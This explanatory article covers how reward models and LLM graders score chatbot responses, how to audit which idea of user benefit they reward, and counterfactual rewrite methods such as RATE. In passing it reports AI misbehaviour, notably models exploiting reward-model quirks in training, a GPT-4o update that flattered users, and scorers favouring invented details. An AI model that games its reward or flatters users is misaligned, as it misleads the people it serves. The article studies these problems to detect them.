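# Auditing Reward Models and AI Graders for the Idea of User Benefit They Reward

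## What reward models and AI graders are, and how they can depart from the stated aim

Developers build chat assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude in two broad phases. First, a language model learns to predict text by training on a very large body of writing. Then, in post-training, developers shape how the model answers people, and much of this work relies on scoring its responses. The model writes a response, a second model rates it, and training updates the first model's weights (the numbers that determine its behaviour) to make highly rated responses more likely. Models do most of the rating because people could not rate responses fast enough.

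A reward model is a language model that developers have retrained solely to return a single number for a given prompt and response. An AI grader, which many papers call an LLM judge, is a general language model given written instructions, the grader prompt, on how to score a response or choose between two. The word "scorer" covers both.

A model drifts during training towards whatever its scorer rates highly. The scorer's ratings therefore imply a conception of user benefit, meaning a view of what makes a response good for the user, even if nobody has written it down. A good response might be one that pleases the user, one that supplies what the user asked for, or one that serves the user's longer-term interests. These conceptions agree on most requests, but they can favour different responses when someone asks for praise of a weak business plan. Several developers publish the conception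 they intend in a document called a model specification or a constitution. Auditing a scorer means finding out which conception its scores reward in practice.

### From preference data to a score

*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2026), a textbook on post-training, describes a basic procedure in which developers train a language model to follow instructions, collect preference data and fit a reward model to it, then optimize the language model against the reward model. Each item of preference data is a pair of responses to the same prompt, with a label for the one that somebody preferred. Developers collect comparisons because telling a better answer from a worse one is much easier than writing a good answer, or a formula for one.

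To make the reward model, developers usually take an existing language model and attach a small layer that turns its internal state at the end of the response into one number. They then fit it with the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical model of paired comparisons. If response A has score r_A and response B has score r_B, the probability that a labeller prefers A is

P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B)).

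Suppose a user asks whether to quit a job, and the reward model gives 2.3 to a warm, encouraging reply and 0.8 to a cooler one that sets out the risks. The gap is 1.5, so the model estimates that labellers would choose the warm reply about 82% of the time (1/(1 + e^−1.5) ≈ 0.82). A gap of 0 corresponds to 50%, a gap of 1 to 73% and a gap of 3 to 95%. Only the gap enters the formula, so adding ten points to both scores does not change the estimate. A score of 2.3 therefore has no meaning on its own, and a higher score on one prompt than on another does not show that the response was better.

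Training minimizes a loss, a number that measures how badly the reward model predicts the labels. For each pair, the Bradley-Terry loss is

loss = −ln P(chosen over rejected).

The loss on this pair is −ln 0.82, about 0.2, if the labeller chose the warm reply, and −ln 0.18, about 1.7, if the labeller chose the cool one. In the second case, training pushes the two scores together or reverses their order. Over many pairs, the gaps settle near values that match the proportion of labellers who prefer each kind of reply. Where 70% of labels favour warmth in otherwise similar replies, the loss is lowest at a gap of ln(0.7/0.3), about 0.85. The other 30%, from labellers who wanted the risks set out, make that gap smaller, but the warm reply still scores higher every time.

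Some information is lost before this stage. Labellers often rate how strongly they prefer one response on a five- or eight-point scale, but according to Lambert the common practice is to reduce that rating to "chosen" and "rejected". A slight preference for one tone of voice then counts the same as a firm objection to bad medical advice.

### How an AI grader differs

Setting up an AI grader takes a prompt but no training run. The best-known example comes from *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena*, where Zheng, Chiang and colleagues (2023) wanted a cheap substitute for human ratings on MT-Bench, their set of 80 multi-turn test questions. Their one-paragraph prompt instructs the grader to act as an impartial judge of two assistants' answers and choose the one that better follows the user's instructions and answers the question. It lists six factors to consider: helpfulness,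 relevance, accuracy, depth, creativity and level of detail. The grader must compare the answers, explain its judgment briefly, ignore the answers' order and length and the assistants' names, and finish with a verdict of A, B or tie. A similar prompt is used to rate a single answer from 1 to 10.

The prompt lists helpfulness first among its factors but doesn't define it. It gives no guidance on users in distress, on leaving a decision to the person who has to live with it, or on whether a user who wants reassurance benefits from getting it. The grader resolves such cases using habits from its own post-training, which often included training on human feedback, as Zheng and colleagues point out. So an AI grader's idea of user benefit lies partly in the grader prompt, which anyone with a copy can inspect, and partly in the model's weights.

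Developers can write down more of what they want in a rubric, a list of criteria for scoring a response, sometimes with weights. Lambert reprints one for a request from a museum curator who wants five obscure artefacts for an exhibition on ancient mysteries. Five of its ten criteria are tagged "hard rule" and five "principle". Conveying intrigue is a hard rule, while communicating information accurately is a principle, combined in one criterion with being well organized. A curator responsible for the exhibition's labels might have put accuracy ahead of intrigue.

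Reward models trade legibility for calibration. *Interpreting Black Box Reward Models* (Sodhi, Li and colleagues, 2026), a study by OpenAI researchers, describes rubrics as readable and steerable by construction but checked against only a small set of human preferences, whereas reward models learn from preference judgments on a very large scale and can pick up habits that nobody understands. Lambert's rule of thumb is that human labels are noisy but have little systematic bias, while labels from AI models have little noise but a good deal of bias. He puts the price of a human preference label at a dollar or more and an AI one at under a cent.

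An AI grader's judgments can also be used to train a reward model. In Anthropic's Constitutional AI method, a language model sees two responses and a principle drawn at random from a written list, then picks the better response. A reward model learns from this preference data. The principles then affect the score only through the reward model's weights, where they can't be read as text.

### What training does with the scores

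Best-of-N is the simplest way to use a scorer. The developer samples N responses to a prompt, scores them and keeps the highest-scoring one. The language model does not change, so best-of-N is a quick way to approximate the effect of training the model with that scorer.

Even this mild procedure can make a rare trait common. Suppose one response in ten opens with praise for the user, and the scorer rates every response with praise above every response without it. With N at 16, the chance that at least one candidate contains praise is 1 − 0.9^16, or 81%, so the share of users who receive praise rises from 10% to 81%. Real preferences are rarely so absolute, so the rise would be smaller, but praise would still become more common. The 30% minority in the job example has little effect for the same reason, because when the two kinds of reply are otherwise equal, selection takes the warm one whenever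 the sample contains one.

Reinforcement learning goes further, because it changes the language model. The model writes responses to a batch of prompts, the scorer rates them, and the training algorithm adjusts the weights to make responses that scored above the model's average more likely and those that scored below it less likely. The cycle repeats over thousands or even millions of batches. None of these steps goes back to the user, the labellers or the specification, and any feature that reliably raises the score will tend to spread, whether or not anybody meant to reward it.

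Developers restrain training against a reward model, usually with a penalty that grows as the language model's output drifts from that of the model they started with. The penalty makes the language model slower to exploit the reward model's quirks but doesn't prevent it. Lambert describes a 2022 experiment in which Anthropic researchers split their preference data in half and fitted a separate reward model to each half. They then trained a language model against one and tracked its scores on both. After roughly 150,000 training samples, gains on the reward model used in training stopped carrying over to the other, which meant the language model was now learning quirks specific to the first.

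### Where the score and the aim come apart

A specification describes the benefit that a developer intends, and several decisions lie between that document and the number that training uses.

A reward model can depart from the stated aim because of who labels its training data. Sodhi and colleagues compared two reward models from a company that wanted one assistant out of both. One was fitted to the preferences of people resembling ordinary ChatGPT users, the other to those of experts who knew OpenAI's policies better. For each model, they searched for a written rubric that would lead an AI grader to the same choices. The rubric for the ordinary users favoured a confident tone and acceptance of the user's premise, and rated concrete deliverables such as code or lists as "highly valued even if minor inaccuracies". The rubric for the experts rewarded keeping to the request and penalized invented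 specifics. Lambert notes that it remains an open question whether the person who wrote a prompt should also label the responses to it, since people may reward agreement with themselves.

The labellers do not account for the whole difference between those reward models, because the two groups also saw different prompts and responses. Choosing which responses to compare is a separate decision from choosing the labellers. A "chosen" response is only the one judged better than the alternative shown, and both may be wrong. If a user describes a plan to stop taking a medicine, and both candidate replies endorse the plan, the label records which endorsement the labeller preferred. Such pairs give no direct evidence of how good a reply that questioned the plan would be, so a reward model trained on them has to extrapolate to score one.

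The wording of an AI grader's prompt partly determines what it rewards, as labellers' judgments do for a reward model. *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution* (2025) uses a prompt nearly identical to the MT-Bench one, except that it asks for a rating of each answer from 1 to 9 and adds "ethicality" to the factors. This addition gives the grader explicit grounds to mark down a reply that manipulates the user. Under the older wording, the grader would have to treat manipulation as a failure of "helpfulness", and might not.

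The same grading prompt can produce different scores when a different model uses it. Zheng and colleagues gave three models pairs of very similar answers, then swapped the order. The prompt told the models not to let order influence their judgment, yet GPT-4 gave the same verdict after the swap in 65% of cases, GPT-3.5 in 46% and Claude-v1 in 24%. The researchers also padded 23 answers by restating list items without adding information. GPT-3.5 and Claude-v1 each rated the padded version better in 91% of cases, and GPT-4 did so in 9%. Developers have since replaced all three models, so the figures don't describe current graders. But they show that a published grader prompt doesn't fully specify the scoring rule unless the model is also named.

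Developers seldom train on one score alone, so the combination of signals also matters. OpenAI writes in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) that its signals try to capture, among other things, whether answers are correct, helpful, safe, consistent with its Model Spec and liked by users, and that the set of signals and their relative weighting shape the resulting behaviour. The company had withdrawn a GPT-4o update that flattered users, and it attributed the flattery partly to changes that had weakened its main signal.

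When several reward signals each cover part of user benefit, some parts can be left out. The method in *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (2025) includes separate reward models for helpfulness and safety. The helpfulness model learned from annotators' comparisons of responses in general conversation, instruction following and reasoning. The safety model learned from expert labels on adversarial prompts and responses with harmful intent. A well-meaning user who grows dependent on the assistant's approval fits poorly into the safety data, so any penalty for flattering that user would have to come from the helpfulness model, which was fitted to what annotators found helpful.

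The formula that combines component scores also affects which responses training favours. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (2025), which sets out an OpenAI training method, gives each response to a safety-related prompt a helpfulness score and a safety score, both between 0 and 1, and multiplies them. A reply with helpfulness 1.0 and safety 0.4 would get 0.40, while a more guarded reply with 0.6 and 0.7 would get 0.42, so training would favour the guarded reply. A plain average would give 0.70 and 0.65, and training would favour the first reply, even if the specification and both component scorers were the same.

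### What an audit of a scorer asks

Auditing a scorer means finding out which traits raise its scores, by how much and on what kinds of prompt, and whether the pattern fits the developer's account of what is good for the user. A trait here is any feature of a response that people can describe in words and add or remove, such as praise or a referral to a professional.

Testing the finished assistant will detect whether it flatters users, but won't identify the cause. The flattery may come from the example responses the assistant learned from before reinforcement learning, from any of several reward signals, or from the instructions that the developer attaches to each conversation. These tests also come after the developer has paid for the training run. Wang, Arcuschin and Conmy (2026), in *Automatically Finding Reward Model Biases*, argue for examining the reward model directly because developers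 can then repair it before they optimize anything against it. However, a preference in a reward model or AI grader may never reach the assistant, so auditing the reward model or grader cannot replace testing the assistant.

Benchmark accuracy is no substitute either. Reward-model benchmarks count how often a scorer ranks the response marked as better above the others, so a scorer that shares a mistake with the people who marked the responses gains points for it. An average also hides which cases the scorer gets wrong. The GPT-4 grader of Zheng and colleagues agreed with human judges more than 80% of the time, about as often as the humans agreed with one another. The disagreements could be spread at random, or they could be largely cases where what pleases the user doesn't serve them. Wang and colleagues examined Skywork-V2-8B, a reward model that ranked first on RewardBench 2 at the time.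 On some topics it gave higher scores to responses with extra spaces between the words, and when users asked about events that had never happened, it tended to favour replies with invented details.

An auditor needs a standard outside the scorer to call such a preference a fault. Wang and colleagues count a trait as a bias when the reward model favours it and a strong general-purpose model, acting as judge, disfavours it. Few people would dispute the judge's verdict on extra spaces. But the judge is itself an AI grader with its own idea of user benefit, so when it disagrees with the reward model about reassurance or advice to see a professional, the disagreement does not show which of them is closer to the specification.

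## Turning ideas of user benefit into testable predictions

An auditor who has no agreed standard of user benefit can write down several rival conceptions and work out which responses would count as better under each. If the scores match one conception's predictions better than the others', the auditor has learned something about what the scorer rewards. Four conceptions cover most disagreements about how a chat assistant should benefit its users: momentary satisfaction, giving users what they asked for, longer-term goods, and users' control over their own lives. To yield predictions, each has to work as a rule for choosing between two responses.

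### Four conceptions

Under momentary satisfaction, the better response is the one the user would rate higher right after reading it. Scores based on this rule would rise with praise, agreement and a confident tone, and fall with unwelcome facts. A thumbs-up button measures something close to momentary satisfaction. *Position* (Anderson, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) argues that current training mostly works this way, because it counts whatever the user endorses at the end of the turn as success.

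If user benefit means giving users what they asked for, the better response is the one that more exactly carries out the request as the user meant it. Scores would rise when a response is complete and follows stated limits on length, format or tone, and fall when it adds things the user didn't request. Whether the response pleases the user wouldn't affect its score. If a novelist asks for the harshest possible review of a chapter, a harsh review would score higher than a gentle one, even though the novelist might have rated the gentle one higher.

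Under longer-term goods, the better response is the one that would leave the user better off weeks or months later in health, skill, true beliefs or relationships, whether or not they asked for that. A grader following this rule would give higher scores to responses that correct false beliefs, refer the user to a doctor when justified, teach, or disagree with bad plans. Anderson and colleagues similarly define well-being by how far a conversation helps someone's life go well over the longer run, and the results they look for include reduced regret and better self-regulation. This rule is harder to apply than the first two because an auditor sees only the text of a response and has to guess which features tend to help people later. The goods can also conflict, as when an honest opinion of a partner's behaviour makes the user's beliefs more accurate and the relationship worse.

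If a grader treats user benefit as control over one's own life, it should favor responses that leave a decision with the user and make them better able to reach it and carry it out. Scores would rise with relevant information, a fair account of the options, and open disagreement that the user can overrule. They would fall with covert steering, withheld information, and help that makes the user less able to manage without the assistant. Anderson and colleagues contrast this "supported agency" with mere deference, in which the assistant treats a user's choice as an order. For example, if someone asks an assistant to pick one of two flats for her, naming one satisfies the request, but adding the main reason also lets her judge whether she agrees.

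Control and longer-term goods favour different responses when people knowingly choose what is bad for them. If a smoker who has decided not to quit asks where he can smoke at an airport, control favours giving only the list of places, while longer-term goods favour adding some encouragement to stop, provided that the encouragement does any good.

An auditor cannot tell from one preference label which of these rules produced it. *Full-Stack Alignment* (Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, 2025) argues more generally that preferences mix people's values with impulse, social pressure and addiction. Someone who puts career before relationships makes the same observable choice whether out of ambition or because of outside pressure. Economists and philosophers have tried to correct for this, for example by discarding choices made under addiction or with poor information. But Edelman and colleagues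 reply that somebody must then decide which conditions disqualify a choice, and they cannot get that answer from the preferences. An auditor likewise has to take the list of longer-term goods above from somewhere other than the preference data.

### What the published specifications ask for

Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic adopts any of the four rules outright. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) states a general aim of maximizing "users' autonomy and ability to use and customize the tool", as far as is safe and feasible. This aim combines control with giving users what they ask for, and the two can conflict when a user asks the assistant to take over decisions that she would otherwise learn to make. The clauses discussed here come from the version of 27 October 2025. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* list two later revisions. The December 2025 revision added principles for users aged 13 to 17, and the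 August 2026 revision clarified, among other things, how the assistant should relate to teenagers and handle false premises. The notes list no change to the clauses discussed here, though both revisions included smaller edits.

Several clauses tell the assistant to consider the user's longer-term interests but limit how far it may act on them. OpenAI wants the assistant to consider how to help users reach their long-term goals, but says it should "never overstep" by pursuing goals that the instructions neither state nor imply. In its example, a user is in a difficult situation with a peer, and the assistant can suggest ways to approach the peer but must never message the peer by itself. The goals in this clause are the user's own, so it is unclear whether the clause covers a benefit she has never mentioned, such as becoming better at awkward conversations.

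Under another clause, the assistant "may politely push back" when a request runs against the user's best interests, as far as the context reveals them, while respecting the user's final decisions. The word "may" permits pushback without specifying when to use it, so a scorer could reward a sentence of concern or give it no credit and be consistent with the clause either way. OpenAI's *Sharing the latest Model Spec*, a post on an earlier version, describes a similar balance between not steering users with an agenda and giving critical feedback "when appropriate".

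OpenAI also tells the assistant to assume, unless there is evidence to the contrary, that users have a weak preference for self-actualization, kindness, truth and the general flourishing of humanity. Serving some longer-term goods therefore becomes part of interpreting the request. These assumptions are defaults and must not override instructions with higher authority. OpenAI leaves open how much a weak preference should count against a clear wish for a quick answer.

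OpenAI set a firmer rule on dependence in October 2025, when it added a section called "Respect real-world ties", which discourages language or behaviour that could contribute to isolation or emotional reliance on the assistant. The section has the document's highest level of authority, so neither users nor developers who build on OpenAI's models can override it. It puts one longer-term good, the user's connection to other people, ahead of what the user asks for. But it gives less guidance on practical reliance, such as having the assistant write every difficult email.

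Authority sometimes settles a conflict that the conceptions of user benefit alone would leave open. In one *Model Spec* example, the developer of a maths tutoring service has told the assistant to give only hints. A pupil demands the full solution, and the approved reply continues with hints because the developer's instructions outrank the pupil's. The example therefore gives no evidence of how OpenAI would weigh the pupil's skill against the pupil's request if the developer had given no such instruction.

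Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models is more explicit in rejecting the simplest conceptions. Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues (2026), in *Claude’s Constitution*, write that by helpfulness they don't mean "naive instruction-following or pleasing the user". They list five things to attend to:

- Immediate desires are the outcomes a user wants from this interaction, read neither too literally nor too liberally. Someone who asks for "a word that means happy" may want several.
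- Final goals are the objectives behind a request, so the model should point out other bugs it notices while fixing one.
- Background desiderata are unstated standards, such as staying in the same programming language.
- Autonomy covers the user's right to decide matters within their own life. The model can object to a way of fixing a bug, but should then attempt the fix the user wants.
- Wellbeing means giving "appropriate weight to the long-term flourishing of the user", without paternalism or dishonesty.

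Immediate desires and background desiderata concern giving users what they asked for, autonomy concerns control, and wellbeing concerns longer-term goods, with final goals somewhere in between. Askell and colleagues deliberately leave the balance among the five to the model's judgment, since they generally prefer judgment to strict rules. They concede that this reduces predictability, transparency and "evaluability" to some extent. It also makes auditing harder, because a wide range of scoring patterns could count as an appropriate balance.

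The constitution yields some definite predictions. It gives as an example of a bad rule always recommending professional help when a conversation turns to emotional topics, even when this doesn't serve the person. Askell and colleagues worry that a model trained on such a rule would generalize towards protecting itself from blame at the expense of the user's needs. A scorer that favoured a referral on every emotional prompt would therefore conflict with the constitution, even if the developer had added this preference out of concern for wellbeing.

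Edelman and colleagues object to this way of recording values. They cite Constitutional AI and OpenAI's specification as examples of values written in plain text without specifying how those values are structured, which leaves the reasoning to whatever model interprets them. They argue that developers then have to keep patching vague principles as new cases arise. They propose more structured representations, but admit that these remain mostly theoretical and have few implementations. For now, labellers or the AI grader reading a specification do the weighing it leaves open, and an audit can show how they have done it.

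### A worked example

The following case is constructed for illustration. A user asks an assistant, for the third time in a week, for a ready-made reply to a difficult message from her sister. The assistant could respond in four ways:

- Reply with praise: a message she can send, and a remark that she is handling the situation with great maturity.
- Reply alone: the same message and nothing else.
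- Reply with explanation: the same message, and two sentences on how to write one, such as acknowledging the sister's complaint before answering it.
- Refusal: no message, and advice to talk to her sister directly.

The four conceptions order them as follows, with 1 as the best.

| Conception | Reply with praise | Reply alone | Reply with explanation | Refusal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Momentary satisfaction | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
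| Giving what was asked | 2 (tied) | 1 | 2 (tied) | 4 |
| Longer-term goods | 4 | 3 | 1 | 2 |
| Control over one's own life | 3 | 2 | 1 | 4 |

Some of these rankings are debatable. Under control, the explanation ranks first because it lets her write the next message herself, and the praise ranks below the reply alone because it encourages her to carry on as she is. Someone who understood control as pure deference would rank the reply alone first. Under longer-term goods, the refusal ranks second, assuming that a conversation would do more for the relationship than a third message she didn't write.

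The ranks become predictions once the responses are set against each other in pairs. Each cell below gives the response that should win.

| Pair | Momentary satisfaction | Giving what was asked | Longer-term goods | Control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Praise or reply alone | Praise | Reply alone | Reply alone | Reply alone |
| Reply alone or explanation | Reply alone | Reply alone | Explanation | Explanation |
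| Reply alone or refusal | Reply alone | Reply alone | Refusal | Reply alone |
| Explanation or refusal | Explanation | Explanation | Explanation | Explanation |

The pair in the last row cannot distinguish the conceptions, because the explanation ranks above the refusal under all of them. A scorer that prefers the explanation could be following any of the four. An auditor could find that the scorer gets a thousand such pairs "right" and still learn nothing about its conception of user benefit. Many ordinary comparisons have the same problem, since a clear and correct answer beats a confused one under every conception. An audit needs pairs whose ranking depends on the conception.

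Together, the other three pairs separate all four conceptions, since no two columns match in those rows. Choosing these pairs required already having the conceptions in mind. Edelman and colleagues similarly observe that finding out whether someone values integrity means asking about particular trade-offs, such as truth against kindness, and that one has to understand integrity to know which trade-offs to ask about.

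Three pairs with two possible winners each give eight possible patterns, only four of which match a conception of user benefit. A scorer that just rewarded length would probably choose the praise in the first pair, the explanation in the second, and the reply alone over a brief refusal in the third, which matches none of the columns. Such a result suggests that the scorer rewards another trait or a mixture of conceptions. A single example could also produce a match by accident, so an auditor needs many prompts, and pairs of responses that differ as little as possible in other ways.

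The example also shows a weakness in the predictions for longer-term goods. If a phone call would end in a quarrel, or the user would simply leave the message unanswered, the refusal drops to last place and the reply alone wins the third pair under every conception. Longer-term goods and control then predict the same results throughout. Telling them apart here depends on what would happen between the two sisters, which cannot be confirmed from a scorer's output. The smoker at the airport is a better test because nobody seriously disputes that smoking is harmful, although whether a sentence of encouragement helps him quit is still an empirical question.

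Repeated requests offer another test. The user's earlier requests should have little effect on how pleased she is with a ready-made reply or whether it is what she asked for. They matter a good deal to the other two conceptions, since a third request in a week suggests growing dependence. An auditor can therefore present the request once as a first request and once with the week's history, and each time compare the reply alone with the reply plus an explanation. Reward-model scores from different prompts are not comparable, so the auditor should compare the score gap between the two responses on each prompt. Suppose the reply alone leads by 1.0 on the first request and by 0.2 on the third. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, its estimated chance of winning falls from 73% to 55%. Counting wins would miss this shift towards teaching her, because the reply alone wins both times.

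A scorer that receives only the latest message cannot respond to the pattern. Anderson and colleagues describe a similar case, in which a user repeatedly seeks reassurance about ambiguous romantic signals. "They're probably just busy" is a reasonable answer once. Repeated over weeks, it can delay an honest assessment, and single-turn evaluation never penalizes the repetition.

### Finding a bias and describing a conception

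Calling a preference a bias assumes a right answer, which is easy to give for the extra spaces that Wang and colleagues found a reward model favouring. An auditor can describe the idea of user benefit a scorer rewards without assuming one. If a scorer chooses the reply alone over the reply with an explanation in 80% of comparable cases, people who disagree about what the user needs can still accept that finding.

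A developer's own specification is the obvious standard for deciding whether such a finding is a fault. In the sister example, the specifications settle some pairs and leave one open. A scorer that consistently favoured the praise would fit badly with Askell and colleagues, who reject the idea that helpfulness means pleasing the user. One that consistently favoured the refusal would conflict with their wish to treat users as intelligent adults, and with OpenAI's instruction to respect users' final decisions. But either document could support the reply alone, because the user has a right to run her own life, or the reply with an explanation, because of her long-term interests. On that pair, an auditor can report what the scorer favours and ask the developer whether it intended that, but reporting a bias would present the auditor's own view of the user's good as a measurement.

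Because of this distinction, auditors should report the two kinds of finding differently. An error rate makes sense for the extra spaces. For the sister's message, readers need to know how often each reply won, on which prompts, and which clause the auditor compared the replies against. Merging both kinds of finding into one score would hide which part rests on a contested judgment.

### The case for rewarding well-being, and the worry about paternalism

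Anderson and colleagues address the separate question of which conception a scorer should reward. They argue that every company providing a language model should let the general public choose a mode that it trains and tests for users' lasting well-being, because people increasingly consult language models about relationships, hard decisions and long-term goals, where the answer they want to hear often differs from the answer that serves them. Their argument is organized around three choices made by default in current training.

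The first question is when to measure benefit. Labels collected within a session can capture the user's next turn, but regret or progress towards a goal appears later. Anderson and colleagues suggest following up days or weeks later with established questionnaires such as the Satisfaction with Life Scale. They also describe signals that are easier to collect because a scorer could check for them in a single response, such as whether it invites the user to consider another person's perspective or keeps emotional support separate from endorsement. Until someone validates these signals against real outcomes, a scorer that rewards them is rewarding an untested theory of well-being.

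Training for each user's satisfaction mostly misses effects on other people, so the paper recommends constraints on harm to others and checks on which groups get affirmed and which get challenged. The four conceptions have the same gap because they all concern only the user. In the example, the sister's interests matter only insofar as a good relationship with her benefits the user. A message that helped the user win the argument unfairly could score well under the first two conceptions, so an auditor who cared about the sister would need a separate test.

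The remaining choice is how the assistant should behave towards the user. Anderson and colleagues propose that users pick a role: a concierge that carries out requests, a collaborator that thinks alongside them, or a coach that challenges them. The assistant should briefly justify any pushback, and the user can overrule it or switch roles.

Anderson and colleagues argue that ordinary preference training can remain the default, since their proposal only adds an option. They also argue that changing the product design without changing training isn't enough, because a model trained for approval will keep working against the design. They accept that measuring long-term outcomes is noisy and intrusive, so they ask for minimal, opt-in measurement. They add that companies already optimize for engagement, which also affects people's lives and isn't audited. That is a fair criticism of engagement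 as a target, but it doesn't show that noisy well-being measures would produce better assistants.

Paternalism is the most serious objection. Any target for well-being contains contested values, and a coach's pushback can become coercive. The paper responds with user choice, reversibility and openness about objectives, but concedes that "opt-in design does not remove all paternalism", because defaults, labels and interface wording still steer people. These safeguards work well for a user who knows she wants a coach. Challenging her respects her control over her life, so the conflict between control and longer-term goods largely disappears. The safeguards help less with the woman who returns for a third reply to her sister and has never chosen a role. Whoever sets the default has to choose for her between the reply alone and the reply with an explanation. Anderson and colleagues would have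 providers audit those defaults as well.

Their proposal also gives auditors a prediction to test. A scorer should favour the reply alone when given the concierge role, and the reply with an explanation when given the coach role. If it ranks the two replies the same way in both roles, training against it would push the model towards the same kind of reply in each.

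## Testing a scorer with pairs of responses that differ in one trait

Testing the predictions in the sister example requires responses that differ in only one trait, which ordinary samples rarely contain. An auditor might instead collect many responses and compare the average scores of those with and without explanations. *RATE* (Reber, Richardson and colleagues, 2024) calls this the naive method. If the responses with explanations also tend to be longer or better spelled, the difference in averages includes the effects of length and spelling, so a scorer that ignored explanations could appear to reward them. Collecting more responses doesn't remove these effects.

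A counterfactual pair avoids this problem. It consists of two responses to the same prompt, edited to differ as nearly as possible in only one trait. Everything else that affects the score is the same in both and cancels out in the comparison.

### The procedure

1. Choose the trait and describe it precisely enough for two readers to agree on whether a response has it. "Helpful" is too vague, while "includes advice on how to write such a message" would do. The auditor also writes down which conceptions of user benefit predict that the trait will win.
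2. Sample prompts on which the trait could plausibly appear, and set some of them aside for the last step.
3. Write the pairs. The auditor samples a response to each prompt and has a language model, the rewriter, edit it so that it gains or loses the trait.
4. Check that the edits produced the trait and left everything else alone.
5. Score the pairs. An AI grader should see each pair in both orders, in case order affects its verdict.
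6. Estimate the size of the effect and its uncertainty.
7. Repeat the measurement on the prompts set aside in step 2.

The audit of Skywork-V2-8B by Wang and colleagues illustrates steps 2 to 4. They wrote 20 topic descriptions, such as requests for emotional support with relationship problems. One language model invented scenarios for each topic, and another wrote prompts for each scenario. They used synthetic prompts because they found it hard to extract coherent topics from public chat logs, and they concede that real users may ask different things. They instructed the rewriter to make minimal changes, keep the length, style and tone, and leave the original's mistakes uncorrected unless the trait required a change.

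They then had GPT-5 mini judge whether the trait was present after editing, and it found the trait in at least 91% of responses for 16 of 17 traits. It also rated from 1 to 10 how well each edit left everything else unchanged, mostly giving 9 or 10. But GPT-5 mini was also one of the rewriters, and a model may overlook the kinds of change it tends to make. In another check, a model that wasn't told the trait had to name the difference between the responses in each pair, and it was nearly always right. Reber and colleagues recommend reading a sample of the rewrites, adjusting the instruction and trying again.

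The first check also helps with interpreting the results. The seventeenth trait, long multi-sentence bullet points in lists of TikTok ideas, appeared in 77% of the rewritten responses and 30% of the unedited ones. That is a difference of 47 percentage points, where a clean test would have 100, so the measured effect of the trait is probably about half the true one.

### Two measures of the effect

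For a reward model, Wang and colleagues use the mean reward difference. If R(x, y) is the reward for response y to prompt x, and A is the trait, then

R(A) = average over prompts and pairs of [R(x, y with A) − R(x, y without A)].

An AI grader that only picks a winner gives no rewards to subtract, so they use the win rate:

J(A) = average over prompts and pairs of J(x, y with A, y without A),

where J is 1 if the grader prefers the response with the trait, 0.5 if it declares a tie, and 0 otherwise. A trait that makes no difference has a mean reward difference of 0 and a win rate of 0.5.

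An auditor can also compute a reward model's win rate for a trait, which is the share of pairs in which the trait raised the score. The win rate can disagree with the mean reward difference. Suppose the response with the trait wins 120 of 200 pairs by 0.2 each and loses the other 80 by 0.6 each. Its win rate is 60%, but its mean reward difference is −0.12. Best-of-N depends only on which response scores higher, while reinforcement learning usually also responds to the size of the gap, so both measures are worth reporting.

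A mean reward difference is expressed in the units of one reward model, so two models could rank every pair identically and still produce gaps of very different sizes. The Bradley-Terry formula in theory gives a gap the same meaning on any reward model, but in practice the size of the gaps depends on how long developers trained the model and how consistent its labels were. Some reward models also learn to predict numerical ratings instead of fitting that formula.

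Reber and colleagues put the gaps on a common scale by reporting Cohen's d, a mean difference divided by a standard deviation, which measures how widely scores are spread. Suppose a trait adds an average of 0.5 to the reward from one model, whose rewards have a standard deviation of 1, and 2.0 to the reward from another, whose rewards have a standard deviation of 8. The raw gap is larger on the second model, but d is 0.5 on the first and 0.25 on the second. The spread also depends on which responses the auditor scored, so the comparison is fair only if every reward model scores the same set. A win rate has no units, so it doesn't need to be standardized.

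### When an edit changes more than the trait

The main threat to the method is that the rewriter may change other things along with the trait. Reber and colleagues demonstrated this with film reviews. Their trait was whether a review starts with a vowel, which should not matter to a reward model. They added typos only to the reviews that started with a vowel, then had GPT-4o rewrite each review to reverse the trait. GPT-4o also corrected the typos, though nobody had asked it to. The scores for one review were as follows.

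| Version | Starts with a vowel | Has typos | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Yes | Yes | −7.6 |
| First rewrite | No | No | −5.6 |
| Rewrite of the rewrite | Yes | No | −5.6 |

Comparing the original with the first rewrite suggests that starting with a vowel lowers the score by 2.0 points, but that difference comes entirely from the spelling. Comparing the two rewrites gives the correct effect, 0, because GPT-4o corrected the spelling in both. Over the whole set of reviews, the estimate from two rewrites stayed near zero as the researchers added typos to more words, while the naive and single-rewrite estimates moved further from zero.

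This double-rewrite correction is the core of RATE, which stands for Rewrite-based Attribute Treatment Estimator. For a response that starts with the trait, the estimated effect is

R(trait removed, then restored) − R(trait removed).

For a response that starts without it, the estimated effect is

R(trait added) − R(trait added, then removed).

RATE averages these differences, either over all responses or within each group. Reber and colleagues warn that the averages for the two groups can differ substantially, so the auditor has to decide which one matters. If an assistant rarely explains its replies and the auditor wants to know whether training would make it do so more often, the relevant average is the effect of adding an explanation.

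The correction depends on two assumptions. The rewriter's unintended changes must be the same whether it adds or removes the trait, and their effect on the score must simply add to the trait's own effect. A rewriter that always corrects typos satisfies the first assumption, but the assumption may fail for many traits that matter for user benefit. A rewriter that adds an explanation might also make the tone warmer, and one that removes an explanation might make the reply curt. Comparing the two rewrites would then count the difference in tone as part of the effect of explaining.

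On real reward models, the naive method gave much larger effects than RATE for length, complexity and helpfulness. Reber and colleagues suggest that the well-known bias of reward models towards long answers may be mainly an artefact of naive comparisons. They also tested a reward model designed to reduce several biases, including length bias, and found less improvement on length with RATE than with the naive method. RATE is cheap enough for routine use, since rewriting 25,000 film reviews twice cost them about $60.

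Rewriting both sides also reduces the influence of the rewriter's own style. *One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, 2026) measured how typical each of 4,800 responses was of ten open language models, then compared that with the scores from five reward models. The correlations were weak on average, around 0.1, but each reward model had correlations of 0.2 to 0.4, positive or negative, with the style of particular language models. So if one model wrote the original and another edited it, part of a score difference could come from the change of author. The test needs access to a model's word probabilities, so it could not include models from OpenAI or Anthropic, which auditors often use as rewriters.

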